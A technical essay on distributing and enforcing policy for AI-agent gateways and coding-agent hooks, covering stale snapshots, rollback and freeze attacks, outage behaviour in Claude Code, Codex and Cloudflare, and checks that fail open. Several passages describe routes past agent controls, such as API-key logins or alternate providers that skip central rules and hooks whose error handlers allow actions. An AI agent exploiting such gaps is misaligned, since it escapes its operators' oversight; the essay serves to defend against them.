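If the shop adopted this rule across its ten copies, all of them would keep the 500-dollar limit until the last had loaded the new one. The average time under the old limit would rise from 30 seconds to about 55, and one stuck copy would hold back the other nine until someone removed it. This makes the rule a poor choice for tightening a limit. The rule makes more sense when two policies depend on each other, so that applying half of a change would be worse than applying none.

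### Finding drift in the records

To find the seventh copy, the shop needs each gateway to report the version it applies. According to Open Policy Agent's *Status* page, an OPA instance can report the revision in force and the times of its last request and its last successful request, download and activation. Comparing these times helps to locate the fault.

| Pattern in the report | Likely cause |
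|---|---|
| Last request is old | The copy has stopped polling |
| Last request is recent, last successful request is old | The copy is polling, but its requests fail |
| Last successful request is recent, revision is old | The server is still offering the old version |
| Last download is newer than last activation | The copy received new rules and could not load them |

OPA sends these reports when a download or an internal state changes, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that a copy is healthy. A copy cut off from the control plane may be unable to report. The shop should keep its own list of the ten copies and query each directly, which OPA supports through a metrics endpoint. The revision is only a text label, so it can show that two copies differ but not which is newer, unless the control plane records the order. Zhao and colleagues propose a number for each applied policy, which would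 make that comparison easy. They also require a gateway to give a reason when a policy fails to take effect, such as an unreachable enforcement point or a conflict between policies.

For each change, a copy's actual staleness window is its activation time minus the publication time. The maximum across the ten copies is more useful than the average, because the average can look low when nine copies update quickly and one never does.

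Reports about gateways still don't show which refunds went out under the old limit. In a design paper on stale policy, Mindburn proposes that every decision record include a digest of the policy (a short fingerprint computed from its full text), the policy's issue and expiry times, the time of the decision, and the result of the freshness check. With those fields, the shop could list every refund above 100 dollars that a copy approved after the change.

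Version numbers can't show that a rule has stopped matching anything after an identifier changed, because all ten copies may still correctly report the newest version. Signs of this include a sudden rise in refusals and a rule that used to match hundreds of calls a day but now matches none. Mindburn proposes a more direct check, in which each policy would carry a digest of the tool descriptions its authors worked from and the gateway would compare it with the current ones. That would catch a renamed tool even if nobody had edited the policy, but not a switch from cents to dollars that left the description unchanged.

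### Rejecting old and forged snapshots

A gateway may also receive something other than what the control plane published. A faulty cache, a server restored from a backup, or an attacker on the network can send it old rules. Software updates have the same problem. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing updates safely, grew out of security flaws that researchers found in Linux package managers. Mindburn recommends several of the framework's controls for policy. In the shop example, version 41 contains the 500-dollar limit and version 42 contains the 100-dollar limit.

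As a first control, the control plane signs each snapshot with a private key, and the gateway verifies the signature with a public key that it received separately. An attacker without the private key can't forge a policy with a 5,000-dollar limit. But version 41 also has a valid signature, so an attacker could present it again in a rollback attack.

OPA's signature check would not prevent an older signed snapshot from replacing a newer one. It verifies the signature, the list of files and the contents of each file, but not when the snapshot was signed. None of the documented steps compares the new snapshot with the one already loaded. An operator who wants protection against this has to add it, for example through OPA's support for custom verification code.

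To prevent rollback, the shop gives each new policy a higher version number. The gateway stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any policy with a lower one. It has to keep this number on disk so that a restart doesn't erase it. The gateway also keeps using the number after the policy it came with has expired. A VMware post on testing The Update Framework's reference software describes a test for the same behavior. If version 42 is faulty, the shop can return to the old limit by publishing the old rules as version 43.

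Increasing version numbers don't stop an attacker from keeping a gateway on the version it already has. In this freeze attack, the gateway checks for updates and always receives version 41, which it accepts because the number is never lower than the stored one. The gateway can detect this only through an expiry time. Signing the full rules again every few minutes would be cumbersome, so The Update Framework uses a small extra file that gives the number and digest of the latest snapshot. An automated process signs this file frequently, with a short expiry. In the shop, the process could sign a new file every minute that lists 42 as the latest version and expires after five minutes. A gateway that stopped receiving these files could then treat its policy as current for at most five minutes.

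The process that signs this file needs a key on a connected server, where an attacker could steal it more easily. The Update Framework allows this because the key can't approve new content. Its specification recommends keeping the keys that can approve new content offline. A software installer needs to check expiry only when it updates, but a gateway uses its policy constantly, so the gateway should check the expiry against a reliable clock at every decision.

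*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular signatures by far the most controversial part of the design and says they address a narrow threat. The case for them is stronger with policy, because the expiry detects crashed polling as well as freeze attacks. A gateway looks the same in either case, and crashed pollers are likely to be much more common than attackers who can intercept a company's internal traffic.

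A snapshot often has several parts, which can come from different versions. The new refund rule might refer to a list of trusted customers, and a gateway could combine it with last month's list. The Update Framework calls this a mix-and-match attack when someone does it deliberately, and prevents it with a signed list of the version numbers that belong together. OPA can load rules and data from several places, but it doesn't guarantee the order in which they load, so its documentation advises combining them centrally where possible.

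Rollback protection can also make gateways reject legitimate updates. An attacker who briefly obtained the signing keys could publish version 9,000,000, after which gateways would reject the real version 43 as old. Operators can recover from this fast-forward attack by replacing the stolen keys and deleting the stored version numbers signed with them. A bug can have a similar effect. Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888* describes a flaw in tough, a client for The Update Framework. When tough encountered a rollback, it wrongly saved part of the update's metadata, which could then block the next update until someone cleared it. A gateway should store a new version number only after that version has passed every check.

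### Age limits and a fast channel for withdrawals

If the whole policy has a single expiry time, a long one allows refunds under outdated rules, while a short one stops order lookups during a brief fault. Mindburn proposes a separate maximum age for each class of action, with shorter limits for payments, deletions, credentials and messages to outsiders than for reading. The shop might allow order lookups under a policy up to an hour old, but require one no more than ten minutes old for emails and three minutes old for refunds.

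A policy's age has to be measured from when the control plane last confirmed that the policy was current. If the gateway counted from the day someone wrote the rules, a good policy unchanged for a year would always be too old. The age limit also has to allow for ordinary faults. With polls every 60 seconds, a one-minute limit would halt refunds whenever a poll came slightly late, while a three-minute limit tolerates two failed polls in a row. Mindburn accepts that high-risk actions may halt when the policy source is down and advises planning for this.

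Some changes can't wait even one minute, such as blocking the refund agent's credentials after someone steals them. Sending a full snapshot for this is wasteful. Styra, whose management product distributes policy to OPA, warns that large snapshots put a heavy load on OPA because each download erases and replaces everything in memory. OPA can also accept delta bundles, which contain only the changes to its data.

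The shop can therefore write one permanent rule, "refuse any agent on the withdrawn list", and send updates to that list through a separate, faster channel. If each gateway fetched the list every five seconds, a withdrawal would take an average of 2.5 seconds to reach it, and one agent would make an average of 0.25 calls in that time. Mindburn adds a counter that rises with each withdrawal. A gateway that receives number 18 after number 16 has missed number 17 and can request the full list.

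The fast channel should only be able to remove permissions. A mistaken entry can then stop an agent from working, which somebody will notice, but it can't let the agent pay out money. Entries can therefore reasonably skip some of the review that a new permission needs. The list also handles tokens that name an old group, as long as the gateway checks the list as well as the token on every call.

### Old permissions and new data

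Even a few seconds of drift can let a person read material added after they lost access. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem and give two examples. In the first, Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers, then asks Charlie to add new material. If a server checks Bob's next request against the old list, Bob can read the new material, which he was never meant to see and could not have read before his removal. In the second, Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it. The documents inherit the folder's permissions, so a server that checks the old permissions would let Bob read them.

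Zanzibar prevents it with a version token, which Google calls a zookie. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service sends Zanzibar a request to check whether he may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token containing the time of that check. The service stores the token with the text. When Bob tries to open the document, the service includes the token in its access request, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the token.

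The order of events guarantees the result:

time of Bob's removal < time in the token ≤ time of the permissions used for Bob's request.

Any permissions recent enough to satisfy the token therefore include Bob's removal. Zanzibar can use any later version, so it can usually answer from a nearby copy. The method needs timestamps that reflect the order of events across data centres, which Google's Spanner database supplies. Instead of building this themselves, smaller organisations can use SpiceDB, which AuthZed describes as an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar with its own version of the token.

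The shop would face the same problem if version 43 of its policy barred the refund agent from reading order notes, and staff then began writing customers' bank details in those notes. A gateway still on version 42 would let the agent read them. To prevent this, the order system could store the minimum policy version, 43, with each new note. The gateway would check that number before releasing the note and, if its own policy was older, fetch the newer one first or refuse the call. The order system has to supply the number because the agent's request doesn't show how new the note is.

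A similar token would deal with the refund retries. When an up-to-date gateway copy refuses the 300-dollar refund, it could record that version 42 made the decision, and every later call in the task would then need version 42 or newer. The outdated seventh copy could no longer approve the refund on a retry, so the chance of approval would stay at 10%, the same as on the first attempt. The gateway copies would have to share this record, because an agent carrying the token could leave it out of a later call.

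### When the current policy is wrong

Every control described so far helps a gateway apply the published policy, even if that policy is wrong. If someone in finance types 1,000 when the limit should be 100, fast distribution spreads a signed, unexpired policy with that mistake to all ten copies within a minute. As Mindburn acknowledges, a fresh policy that permits too much can still allow bad actions.

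A policy can also become wrong without anyone changing it. *GitOps Policy Drift*, by NTCTech, describes software that continually compares a system's running configuration with a central repository and corrects any difference. In its example, a company adds a network restriction for an audit. Two years later, the company has redesigned the protected system, a newer standard has replaced the audit requirement, and the engineers who made the decision have left. The software still enforces the restriction, and every dashboard shows success. The example is a composite and names no company, but the mechanism is plausible because the software has no record of why the rule exists.

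NTCTech proposes giving each rule an owner and a date by which somebody must justify it again. When the date passes, the system flags the rule for review but keeps enforcing it. Otherwise, the shop's 100-dollar limit could lapse because its owner was on holiday and missed the review, allowing 450-dollar refunds again. This review date differs from a snapshot's expiry, after which a gateway should stop treating its copy as current.

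## Running when the control plane cannot be reached

A snapshot's expiry matters most when the gateway can't fetch a newer one. The control plane may have crashed, the network may have failed, or the gateway's credentials may have expired. In each case, the only signal the gateway gets is a failed poll. It can then keep enforcing the last policy it accepted, run without a policy, allow only safe actions, or stop.

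The risk of using an old snapshot depends on why the control plane can't be reached. If the control plane is down for everyone, the finance team can't publish a new refund limit, so the gateways probably still have the current one. If only the seventh gateway copy has lost its connection, finance can publish version 43 while that copy continues to apply version 42. A failed poll looks the same in both cases, so the shop needs a setting it can accept in either.

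### What the gateway still has

A running gateway has its policy in memory, so it can keep making decisions. The shop's limits on policy age then restrict the agent in stages. If the control plane fails at 14:00, each copy of the gateway will have last confirmed its policy between 13:59 and 14:00, so refunds stop by 14:03, emails by 14:10 and order lookups by 15:00.

During a three-hour outage, that protection would hold up all but about 340 of the roughly 24,300 refunds the shop normally makes in that time with 900 tasks running at once, even though the policy probably hadn't changed. The shop could instead limit the refund amount, for example by allowing refunds of up to 20 dollars under a policy up to four hours old.

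A gateway that restarts while the control plane is unreachable can keep running only if it saved its policy snapshot to disk. It should repeat the checks it makes on a downloaded snapshot and include the time it was off when calculating the snapshot's age. A timer that resets on every restart would make a two-hour-old policy look new.

Cold starts are routine where gateways run in containers that lose their files when they stop, because every restart, every deployment and every extra copy for a busy hour is then a cold start. Running without a policy would let the agent refund any amount. Refusing every call is safer, but if the load balancer still sends a tenth of the calls to the cold copy, the share of 40-call tasks that meet at least one refusal is

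1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 98.5%.

The cold copy should therefore report that it isn't ready. The load balancer can then send its traffic to the other nine, which each take 11% more. If an engineer deploys new gateway software to all ten copies during the outage, none of them will have a policy, so it makes sense to halt deployments until the control plane is back.

The shop could also build a small policy into the gateway software that allows order lookups and refuses everything else. This needs no control plane, and the policy's age matters little because it permits only lookups. Its age would still be a problem if lookups became sensitive, for example because staff began writing bank details in the order notes.

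If all ten gateway copies fail, none is left to apply a fallback. Refunds then stop if the refund system accepts calls only from the gateway, but every refund can go out unchecked if the agent also has a credential for calling that system directly. An engineer under pressure to restore service may even set up this direct access deliberately.

### How the control plane affects availability

Suppose the gateway works 99.95% of the time and, on every call, needs an answer from a control plane that works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of time when both work is

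0.9995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9985, or 99.85%.

If the gateway needs the control plane to answer calls, downtime over a 30-day month rises from about 22 minutes for the gateway alone to about 65 minutes. With a snapshot that never expires, a running gateway can answer calls without the control plane, so its availability returns to 99.95%, but it may apply old rules for as long as an outage lasts.

A snapshot that expires covers only part of a long outage. In the worst case the outage begins just before the next refresh, so the time the snapshot is certain to cover is

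life of the snapshot − time between refreshes.

If a policy snapshot is valid for 30 minutes and the gateway refreshes it every five, the gateway can run for at least 25 minutes after losing the control plane. A control plane with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes a month. The snapshot covers all of that downtime if it comes as 43 separate one-minute outages, but a single 43-minute outage could leave the gateway without a valid policy for 18 minutes. Over a year, 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours of downtime, enough for two three-hour outages. The longest likely outage is therefore a better guide than the availability percentage when choosing how long a snapshot stays valid.

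Without a snapshot, many short outages do more harm than one long outage with the same total downtime, because each interrupts every task under way. If the gateway fails closed, one 43-minute outage affects the 400-second refund tasks that start within a period of about 50 minutes, or 0.1% of the month's tasks. Forty-three one-minute outages affect those that start within about 330 minutes in total, or 0.8%.

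Gateways that use snapshots still depend on the control plane during a cold start. If each of the ten copies restarts once a day at a random time and loses its snapshot, 1.25 copies on average will restart during a three-hour outage.

### Claude Code

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get rules from a central service but apply them inside the agent program instead of in a gateway, so a user who can modify the program can bypass them. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes Claude Code's version as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". When the central service is unreachable, though, the same choice arises as with a gateway.

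Claude Code fetches its rules at startup and then every hour. If it has a cached copy, it applies that copy immediately and fetches a new one in the background. If the fetch fails, it keeps using the cached copy, and Anthropic documents no maximum age for that copy.

On a cold start, Claude Code by default lets developers work even if it can't fetch the rules, although any rules that administrators have installed on the computer itself still apply. When a developer signs in at startup, it waits up to five seconds for the rules. Otherwise it opens the session immediately, so the agent may run briefly without the fetched rules even when nothing is wrong.

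Unattended agents are more exposed to this than interactive sessions are. The warning about a failed fetch appears only in interactive sessions. Some rules, such as hooks, also need a user's approval, which a non-interactive run can't ask for. The run applies these rules for that run only and doesn't cache them. On a build server where nobody opens an interactive session, every run therefore starts without a cached copy of these rules, and during an outage every run would go ahead without them.

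Administrators can reverse the default with a setting called "forceRemoteSettingsRefresh". Claude Code then waits at startup for a fresh copy of the rules and exits if it can't get one, even if it has a copy from five minutes ago. The setting normally arrives with those rules, so a computer that has never completed a fetch doesn't have it. To cover the first start, an administrator has to put it on the computer through device-management software or a settings file.

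A company can also host its own Claude Code gateway, which delivers the rules in place of Anthropic's server. Clients that sign in through this gateway exit if they can't reach it at startup, without any extra setting. But the hourly refresh fails open whether the rules come from Anthropic or the gateway, so a session that is already open keeps its old rules however long an outage lasts.

### Codex

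OpenAI added centrally managed rules, which it calls requirements, to Codex around the end of January 2026. At first, Codex continued without the rules when it couldn't fetch them. On 27 February, OpenAI changed the source code to make Codex fail closed.

In the code from that spring, Codex first looks for a cached copy of the rules. If the copy has a valid signature, belongs to the same user and account, and is less than 30 minutes old, Codex uses it without contacting the server. Otherwise, Codex makes up to five attempts to fetch the rules, with a limit of 15 seconds for all five together. If they fail, Codex stops loading its configuration and reports an error. Retries therefore help when the server quickly returns an error, but a server that never answers can use up all 15 seconds on the first attempt.

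While Codex runs, it fetches the rules every five minutes and saves them to a file on disk, where each copy is valid for 30 minutes. The running session still uses the rules it started with. A new session can also start with rules that are almost 30 minutes old, even when the server is working normally, if no other session has refreshed the file.

The documentation took longer to change. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* still stated that Codex "continues without the managed requirements layer" if it has no valid cached copy of the rules and can't fetch them. By August, *Agentic Configuration Management* (2026), a blog post about Codex, was citing newer OpenAI documentation that said Codex refuses to start in that case.

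For at least three months, then, the documentation contradicted the code on what happens in an outage. An administrator who relied on the documentation would have expected developers to keep working, but Codex would have locked some of them out. Copies of Codex from before the February change still fail open.

### A three-hour outage in both systems

The events in this example are illustrative, but the intervals come from Anthropic's documentation and the spring 2026 Codex code. The example assumes a partial failure, where only the services delivering the rules are down, while sign-in and the models keep working. Claude Code fetches its rules from the same address it normally uses for the model, so a complete outage there would stop the agent too.

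A Codex session starts at 13:28 and a Claude Code session at 13:30, each on its own computer. At 13:55 the company bans a command that uploads files. At 13:58 the Codex session refreshes its cache, which saves the ban to disk. Both services stop responding at 14:00 and return at 17:00.

| Time and event | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, forced refresh | Codex, spring 2026 code |
|---|---|---|---|
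| 14:00, services fail | Open session continues | Open session continues | Open session continues |
| 14:10, restart | Starts without the ban | Exits | Starts with the ban |
| 14:28 | No change | No change | Cached copy expires |
| 14:40, restart | Starts without the ban | Exits | Refuses to start |
| 14:40, first start on a new computer | Starts with no central rules | Exits if the setting is on the computer | Refuses to start |
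| 17:00, services return | Restarts get the ban | Starts again, with the ban | Starts again, with the ban |

If nobody restarts the original Claude Code session, its polls at 14:30, 15:30 and 16:30 fail. It receives the ban at 17:30, 3 hours and 35 minutes after the company published it. Without the outage, it would have taken 35 minutes. The original Codex session doesn't apply the ban until the developer restarts it, with or without an outage.

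The larger difference is in who can start work. By default, Claude Code lets everyone start, including the person on the new computer. That session has no central rules until it polls at 17:40, 40 minutes after the service returns. Forced refresh blocks every new start for three hours. Codex blocks new starts for 2 hours and 32 minutes on the computer with a recent cached copy, and for the full three hours on the new one.

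The behaviour that OpenAI documented in May would have been the least protective in this example. A Codex session that started at 14:40 would have run without the ban or any other rule from the cloud service, even though a copy of the policy from 13:58 was still on disk. Claude Code's default at least keeps the old rules. An expiry time makes a system safer only if the system enforces something stricter than the old policy once it expires.

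Neither company describes a mode that limits the agent to safe actions until the rules arrive. With Claude Code, an organization can get something similar by installing strict rules on each computer, because those apply when the server's rules are missing. Local rules don't help with Codex in its stricter form, because the program doesn't start without the server's rules.

### Cloudflare's outage of 12 June 2025

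Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites and company networks, had an outage nearly this long, at 2 hours and 28 minutes. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes the failure of Workers KV, a data store where many of the company's products keep configuration and sign-in data. During the outage, 90.22% of requests to the store failed. Part of the store ran on an outside cloud provider that was itself down.

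Cloudflare Access, which controls who can open a company's internal applications, keeps its policies and user identities in that store. Cloudflare designed Access to fail closed when it can't fetch either, so every identity-based login failed. Gateway, Cloudflare's traffic filter, also failed closed so that traffic couldn't bypass customers' rules, and people who used it as a proxy couldn't connect. AI Gateway, which passes applications' requests on to AI models, keeps its configuration in the same store, and its error rate peaked at 97%.

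Rules that needed no lookup kept working. Access still accepted service tokens and applied rules based on IP addresses. Most of Gateway's DNS filtering continued, but requests failed when a rule depended on the user's identity.

The refund agent's rules would divide in the same way. The gateway can check a 100-dollar limit using only the amount in the call, but it may need the customer's record to apply a higher limit for loyal customers. If so, it can't apply that rule while the customer database is down, even with a valid policy snapshot. The shop therefore has to plan for missing data as well as missing policy.

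Cloudflare's engineers had to remove dependencies by hand during the outage. After more than an hour, the Gateway team began work to let Gateway run without full identity and device checks. Later, other teams cut off identity lookups to reduce the load on the store. When storage began to recover, so many services refilled their caches at once that they hit rate limits. Cloudflare has since been building tools to bring services back gradually.

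Failing closed also put load on other systems. A sharp rise in registration requests from user devices strained several Cloudflare locations, and some ordinary web traffic through São Paulo, Philadelphia, Atlanta and Raleigh slowed down or failed. Agents that keep retrying refused calls could cause a similar surge. Hartman and Desai don't estimate how much failing closed hurt customers or how much harm it prevented, so we can't tell from the outage whether failing closed was the right choice for each product.

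Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Workers KV used two storage providers until early 2025, when Cloudflare dropped one, partly because it was hard to keep their data consistent. Cloudflare knew the risk of depending on one provider and meant to do so only while it built its own storage. After the outage, it couldn't simply switch the old provider back on, because the infrastructure for running both was gone and the code had fallen out of date.

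Cloudflare has since added its own database as a second store. It sends every write to both stores and reads from both at once, so neither can fail unnoticed. A backup control plane for the shop could also fail unnoticed if the gateways used it only in an emergency, so they should fetch policy from it regularly.

Caching also involved a trade-off between availability and freshness. Workers KV's cached values expire so that changes can spread worldwide within about 60 seconds, which probably also explains why the cache could answer so few requests during an outage of more than two hours.

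### Circular dependencies

The outage also disabled some of the tools for dealing with it. The emergency override for disconnecting WARP, the program that connects users' devices to Cloudflare, needed Workers KV. Most customers couldn't sign in to Cloudflare's dashboard either. Password logins needed Turnstile (Cloudflare's test for bots), Google logins needed Workers KV, and company single sign-on needed Access, all of which were failing. Cloudflare's API still worked, so customers who already had credentials for it could use it to change their settings.

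Claude Code's documentation describes several smaller circular dependencies of this kind. In one, with forced refresh on, an expired login makes the settings fetch fail, and the program would then exit before the user could renew the login. Anthropic therefore exempts the "claude auth" commands, which handle signing in, from forced refresh.

If a computer needs a proxy to reach the policy server, the company has to configure that proxy on the computer, even if the server also delivers the proxy address with the other rules. Otherwise the computer can't fetch any of the rules. A cached copy doesn't solve this, because Claude Code ignores a cached proxy, certificate or credential until the server confirms it. A bad value could redirect the fetch that would correct it.

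A user's local setting can block the update that would correct it. If a user points Claude Code at another model provider through a variable in the command line, the program skips fetching settings from the server. The administrator can't clear the variable from the server, because the correction would arrive through that fetch.

The shop can find its circular dependencies by listing what each recovery step needs. If staff and gateways use the same sign-in service to reach the control plane, a failure of that service stops the gateways from polling and locks out the staff trying to restore them. Similarly, if the fast list of withdrawn agents runs on the control plane's servers, nobody can block a stolen credential during an outage, and gateways that continue on their last accepted policy will keep accepting the credential.

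### Backup routes with weaker checks

During an outage, people look for another way to work, which may lack the usual checks. When Codex had an outage on 25 September 2026, OpenAI said 21 minutes after its first status update that logging in with an API key would restore access, according to Prismix's copy of the updates, *Issues with Codex* (2026). But in the spring version of the code, Codex fetches central rules only for users who sign in with ChatGPT on a Business or Enterprise plan. Unless OpenAI had changed this by September, developers who followed the advice worked without those rules.

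Rules stored on the computer itself would have closed much of the gap. OpenAI lets administrators install requirements through device management on a Mac or in a system file, and these requirements apply however the user signs in. They protect the backup route only if administrators repeat the important restrictions in these local requirements.

Claude Code has a similar gap. It does not apply Anthropic's central rules when a user switches to another provider of the same models, such as Amazon Bedrock. A team might switch because Anthropic's service is down. Here too, an administrator can install the rules on each computer. A company that regularly uses another provider can deliver them through its self-hosted gateway.

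Cloudflare deliberately weakened one of its checks. Turnstile gives a token to a visitor who passes its test, and the website then sends the token to Cloudflare for validation. When validation began to fail, Cloudflare let visitors through using emergency switches it had already built. This kept the main protection, since a bot that failed the test still received no token, but gave up a smaller one, since someone with a valid token could use it more than once.

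The refund agent may have unlisted backup routes, such as an old refund interface that bypasses the gateway and still accepts the agent's credentials. The shop can remove those credentials and put a second cap inside the refund system, which would apply to the agent's refunds on every route.

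## Finding checks that allow an action when they break

A call that passes through the gateway can still go unchecked, even if the operator has set the gateway to fail closed. That setting usually covers only one kind of failure, but a check depends on several pieces of software that each handle errors in their own way.

AI Agent Assembly's *Protection and enforcement* documents a gateway that denies every action if it finds no policy. But if a deny rule within a policy refers to a value the gateway can't look up, the rule doesn't fire, so the gateway can allow an action the rule forbids.

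The shop can find gaps like this by following a refund through each step of the check and working out what happens if that step breaks. Several examples below come from the hooks that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code run before an action. Hooks sit beside the agent rather than in a gateway, but their designers also have to choose whether a broken check allows or blocks the action.

### The check never runs

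Cursor's *Hooks* describes a "failClosed" setting that blocks an action if a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid data. The setting has no effect if Cursor never starts the hook, which can happen when Cursor runs agents in the cloud. These agents sometimes begin a task in a read-only environment, where no hooks run. Cloud agents also never run hooks saved in a user's home directory or the hook made for calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A team that tested either kind of hook on a laptop would lose the check when it moved the work to the cloud. The team could instead put the check in Cursor's general hook for all tools and keep it in the project's repository, because that hook does run in the cloud once the agent has a writable environment.

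A check can also miss a call because of a filter. Claude Code skips a hook whose filter doesn't match the call, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, a guide to a commercial agent gateway, warns about deny rules that name a nonexistent tool. Such a rule never fires, so a broad allow rule below it lets the call through, even though the list still appears to contain a safeguard. If the shop's tool is called "issue_refund" and a deny rule names "refund_issue", refunds continue without a limit.

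Products also differ in what they do with an empty policy. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* states that the gateway allows a request when it has no rules. An AgentCore engine with no policies denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. SecureAuth also denies by default, but it gives each new organisation a rule that allows every call until someone edits or deletes it. An update that accidentally erased the shop's rules would therefore block every request on AgentCore and allow every request on agentgateway.

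Some checks run only once. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes rules that decide which tool servers a user may register. If an administrator later bans a server, the ban doesn't remove an existing registration or stop the server if it is already running. Docker advises adding rules that apply each time someone uses a tool.

A gateway may also run the wrong check. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes a flaw in versions of agentgateway before 1.4.0. When a client continued an earlier session, the gateway took the connection from that session but the policy from the current request. If the two belonged to different routes, a call could reach a sensitive server under another server's looser policy. The project rated the flaw high severity. Version 1.4.0 stores the destination with each session and rejects a request that selects a different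 one.

### The decision service is unreachable

Cisco's DefenseClaw installs hooks that query a gateway to check whether a coding agent may take an action. Three of its settings use the words "open" and "closed", and Cisco's *Fail modes* explains how they differ.

"DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY" applies when the hook can't reach the gateway or the gateway returns a status code in the 500s, which indicates a server fault. "hook_fail_mode" applies when the gateway returns a code in the 400s, which indicates a problem with the request, or sends a reply the hook can't use. "DEFENSECLAW_FAIL_MODE" overrides "hook_fail_mode" in a single terminal window. By default, DefenseClaw fails open in all of these cases.

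| "hook_fail_mode" | Strict availability | Unreachable, or error in the 500s | Error in the 400s, or unusable reply | Cisco recommends it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | off | Allowed | Allowed | Laptops, build servers, best-effort production |
| closed | off | Allowed | Blocked | Strict production for one customer |
| open | on | Blocked | Allowed | No listed use |
| closed | on | Blocked | Blocked | Regulated systems shared by several customers |

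Operators may not realize that every action still goes through while the gateway is down when "hook_fail_mode" is set to closed. This is true even in the configuration that Cisco recommends for strict production. Cisco reasons that a brief gateway restart shouldn't stop a developer's work, while a nonsensical answer from the gateway probably means a configuration error that somebody should know about.

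The division also makes the result depend on a status code. Suppose the operator has set only "hook_fail_mode" to closed, and the gateway fails while processing a request. The hook blocks the action if the gateway returns a 400 error but allows it if the gateway returns a 500 error. A software update that changed the status code for that fault from 400 to 500 could therefore make the hook allow an action it used to block.

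DefenseClaw's configuration file can mislead too. It may contain older fields, "claude_code.fail_mode" and "codex.fail_mode", which default to closed, but the hook scripts never read them. An auditor could find "closed" in the file while the hooks fail open. Cisco's configuration editor labels these fields, but someone who reads the file directly won't see the labels.

A gateway can use several outside services, each with its own setting for what happens when that service fails. In Olivier's setup, "failureMode" makes agentgateway deny a call when the decision service fails. A separate "failureMode" covers external processing servers, which can change a request's headers. According to agentgateway, the gateway blocks requests by default when such a server is unavailable, but an operator can set it to forward them.

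These settings can interact. Suppose one of these servers adds each customer's loyalty tier to the request, and the shop lets it fail open so a fault doesn't stop sales. When the server goes down, the decision service still works but receives requests with no tier. The way the refund rule handles the missing value then determines whether a large refund goes out.

### The reply is an error or can't be read

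The safest way to read a decision service's reply is to accept only a narrow set of answers as permission. agentgateway's *External authorization* describes this approach for services that agentgateway queries over ordinary HTTP. Only a status code in the 200s, which indicates success, allows the request, and any other code denies it. An unexpected error can't be mistaken for approval unless the service returns it with a code in the 200s.

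By default, Cursor allows an action when the hook checking it fails. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code. Cursor reads the hook's reply if the code is 0, blocks the action if it is 2, and treats any other code as a failure. A Python program that crashes normally returns 1, so a bug that crashes a Python hook lets the action through unless "failClosed" is on. Cursor recommends that setting for security-critical hooks on MCP calls.

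A hook can also exit normally but return unreadable output. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes a hook that stopped the agent from sending code to a shared repository. Each refusal was a JSON message that included the blocked command, and some commands contained characters that made the JSON invalid. The hook correctly refused these commands and returned exit code 0, but Cursor 2.5.17 couldn't read the refusals and ran the commands without a warning. Cursor's staff confirmed the problem and called failing open the wrong default for security hooks.

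The user fixed the hook by building its reply with a tool that handles special characters correctly. Exiting with code 2 would also work, because it blocks the action without any JSON. Either fix is more reliable than trying to list the characters that cause trouble.

A later version of Cursor had the opposite problem and blocked actions it should have allowed. Some hooks returned "null", the JSON value for nothing, when they found no reason to block an action. Earlier versions treated this as permission, but a user of version 3.4.17, built in May 2026, found that it blocked the action. The report, *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, described Cursor as unusable. Staff confirmed a bug and said that Cursor should treat "null" like an empty reply. In the meantime, they advised returning an empty JSON object or an explicit "allow".

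It is better for a check to return an explicit decision, because the meaning of an empty response depends on the product and sometimes on its version. In Claude Code, if a hook ends normally without a response, the call goes on to the normal permission check. Anthropic explains that a hook can refuse a call, but an empty response doesn't approve one. This protects the user only if the normal check would catch the action.

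When a hook catches its own error, the failure can go undetected by every setting outside the hook. On Windows, Cursor added an invisible byte order mark (BOM) to the start of the data it sent to hooks, and standard JSON parsers rejected the data. According to *On Windows, Cursor's hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM*, a hook that caught this error and returned an empty object would let every command through, because it hadn't crashed and its reply was valid JSON.

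Turning on "failClosed" didn't solve this for the user who wrote *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* in August 2026. The hook was meant to keep the agent out of a private folder, but the agent read files there anyway. When the user ran the hook by hand, it refused correctly, so the user concluded that Cursor had never started it. Staff replied that the hook was running, but that the marker caused an error and the hook's own error handler then allowed the action. The manual test had worked because its input didn't contain the marker. After the user changed the hook to remove the marker before reading the data, it blocked the agent.

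Removing the marker fixes only this error. The error handler should also return a refusal, so that the next unexpected input doesn't let an action through unchecked. Logging each time a check starts and each time it fails would also have helped, because the users in both Windows reports first suspected that Cursor had skipped the hook. The user in the earlier report found the cause by recording the raw input.

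### The rule can't be evaluated

A rule may refer to something the request doesn't contain, even when every service works and every reply is readable. agentgateway has three kinds of rule, written in an expression language called CEL. It refuses a request if any "deny" rule matches or any "require" rule doesn't. If there are any "allow" rules, at least one must also match.

When agentgateway can't evaluate an expression, it treats the expression as false. A broken "require" rule therefore refuses the request, while a broken "deny" rule doesn't block it. In the documentation's example, a login token must name the right service. The rules "require that the token names my service" and "deny if the token names another service" give the same result when the token names a service. If there is no token, only the "require" rule refuses the request, and the documentation recommends that form for any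 mandatory condition.

The shop's refund limit shows the same difference. The shop could write it as "deny if the amount exceeds 100", with other refunds allowed, or as "allow only if the amount is at most 100". Suppose a call arrives without an amount field.

| Amount in the call | "Deny if the amount exceeds 100" | "Allow only if the amount is at most 100" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 dollars | Allowed | Allowed |
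| 450 dollars | Refused | Refused |
| Missing | Allowed | Refused |

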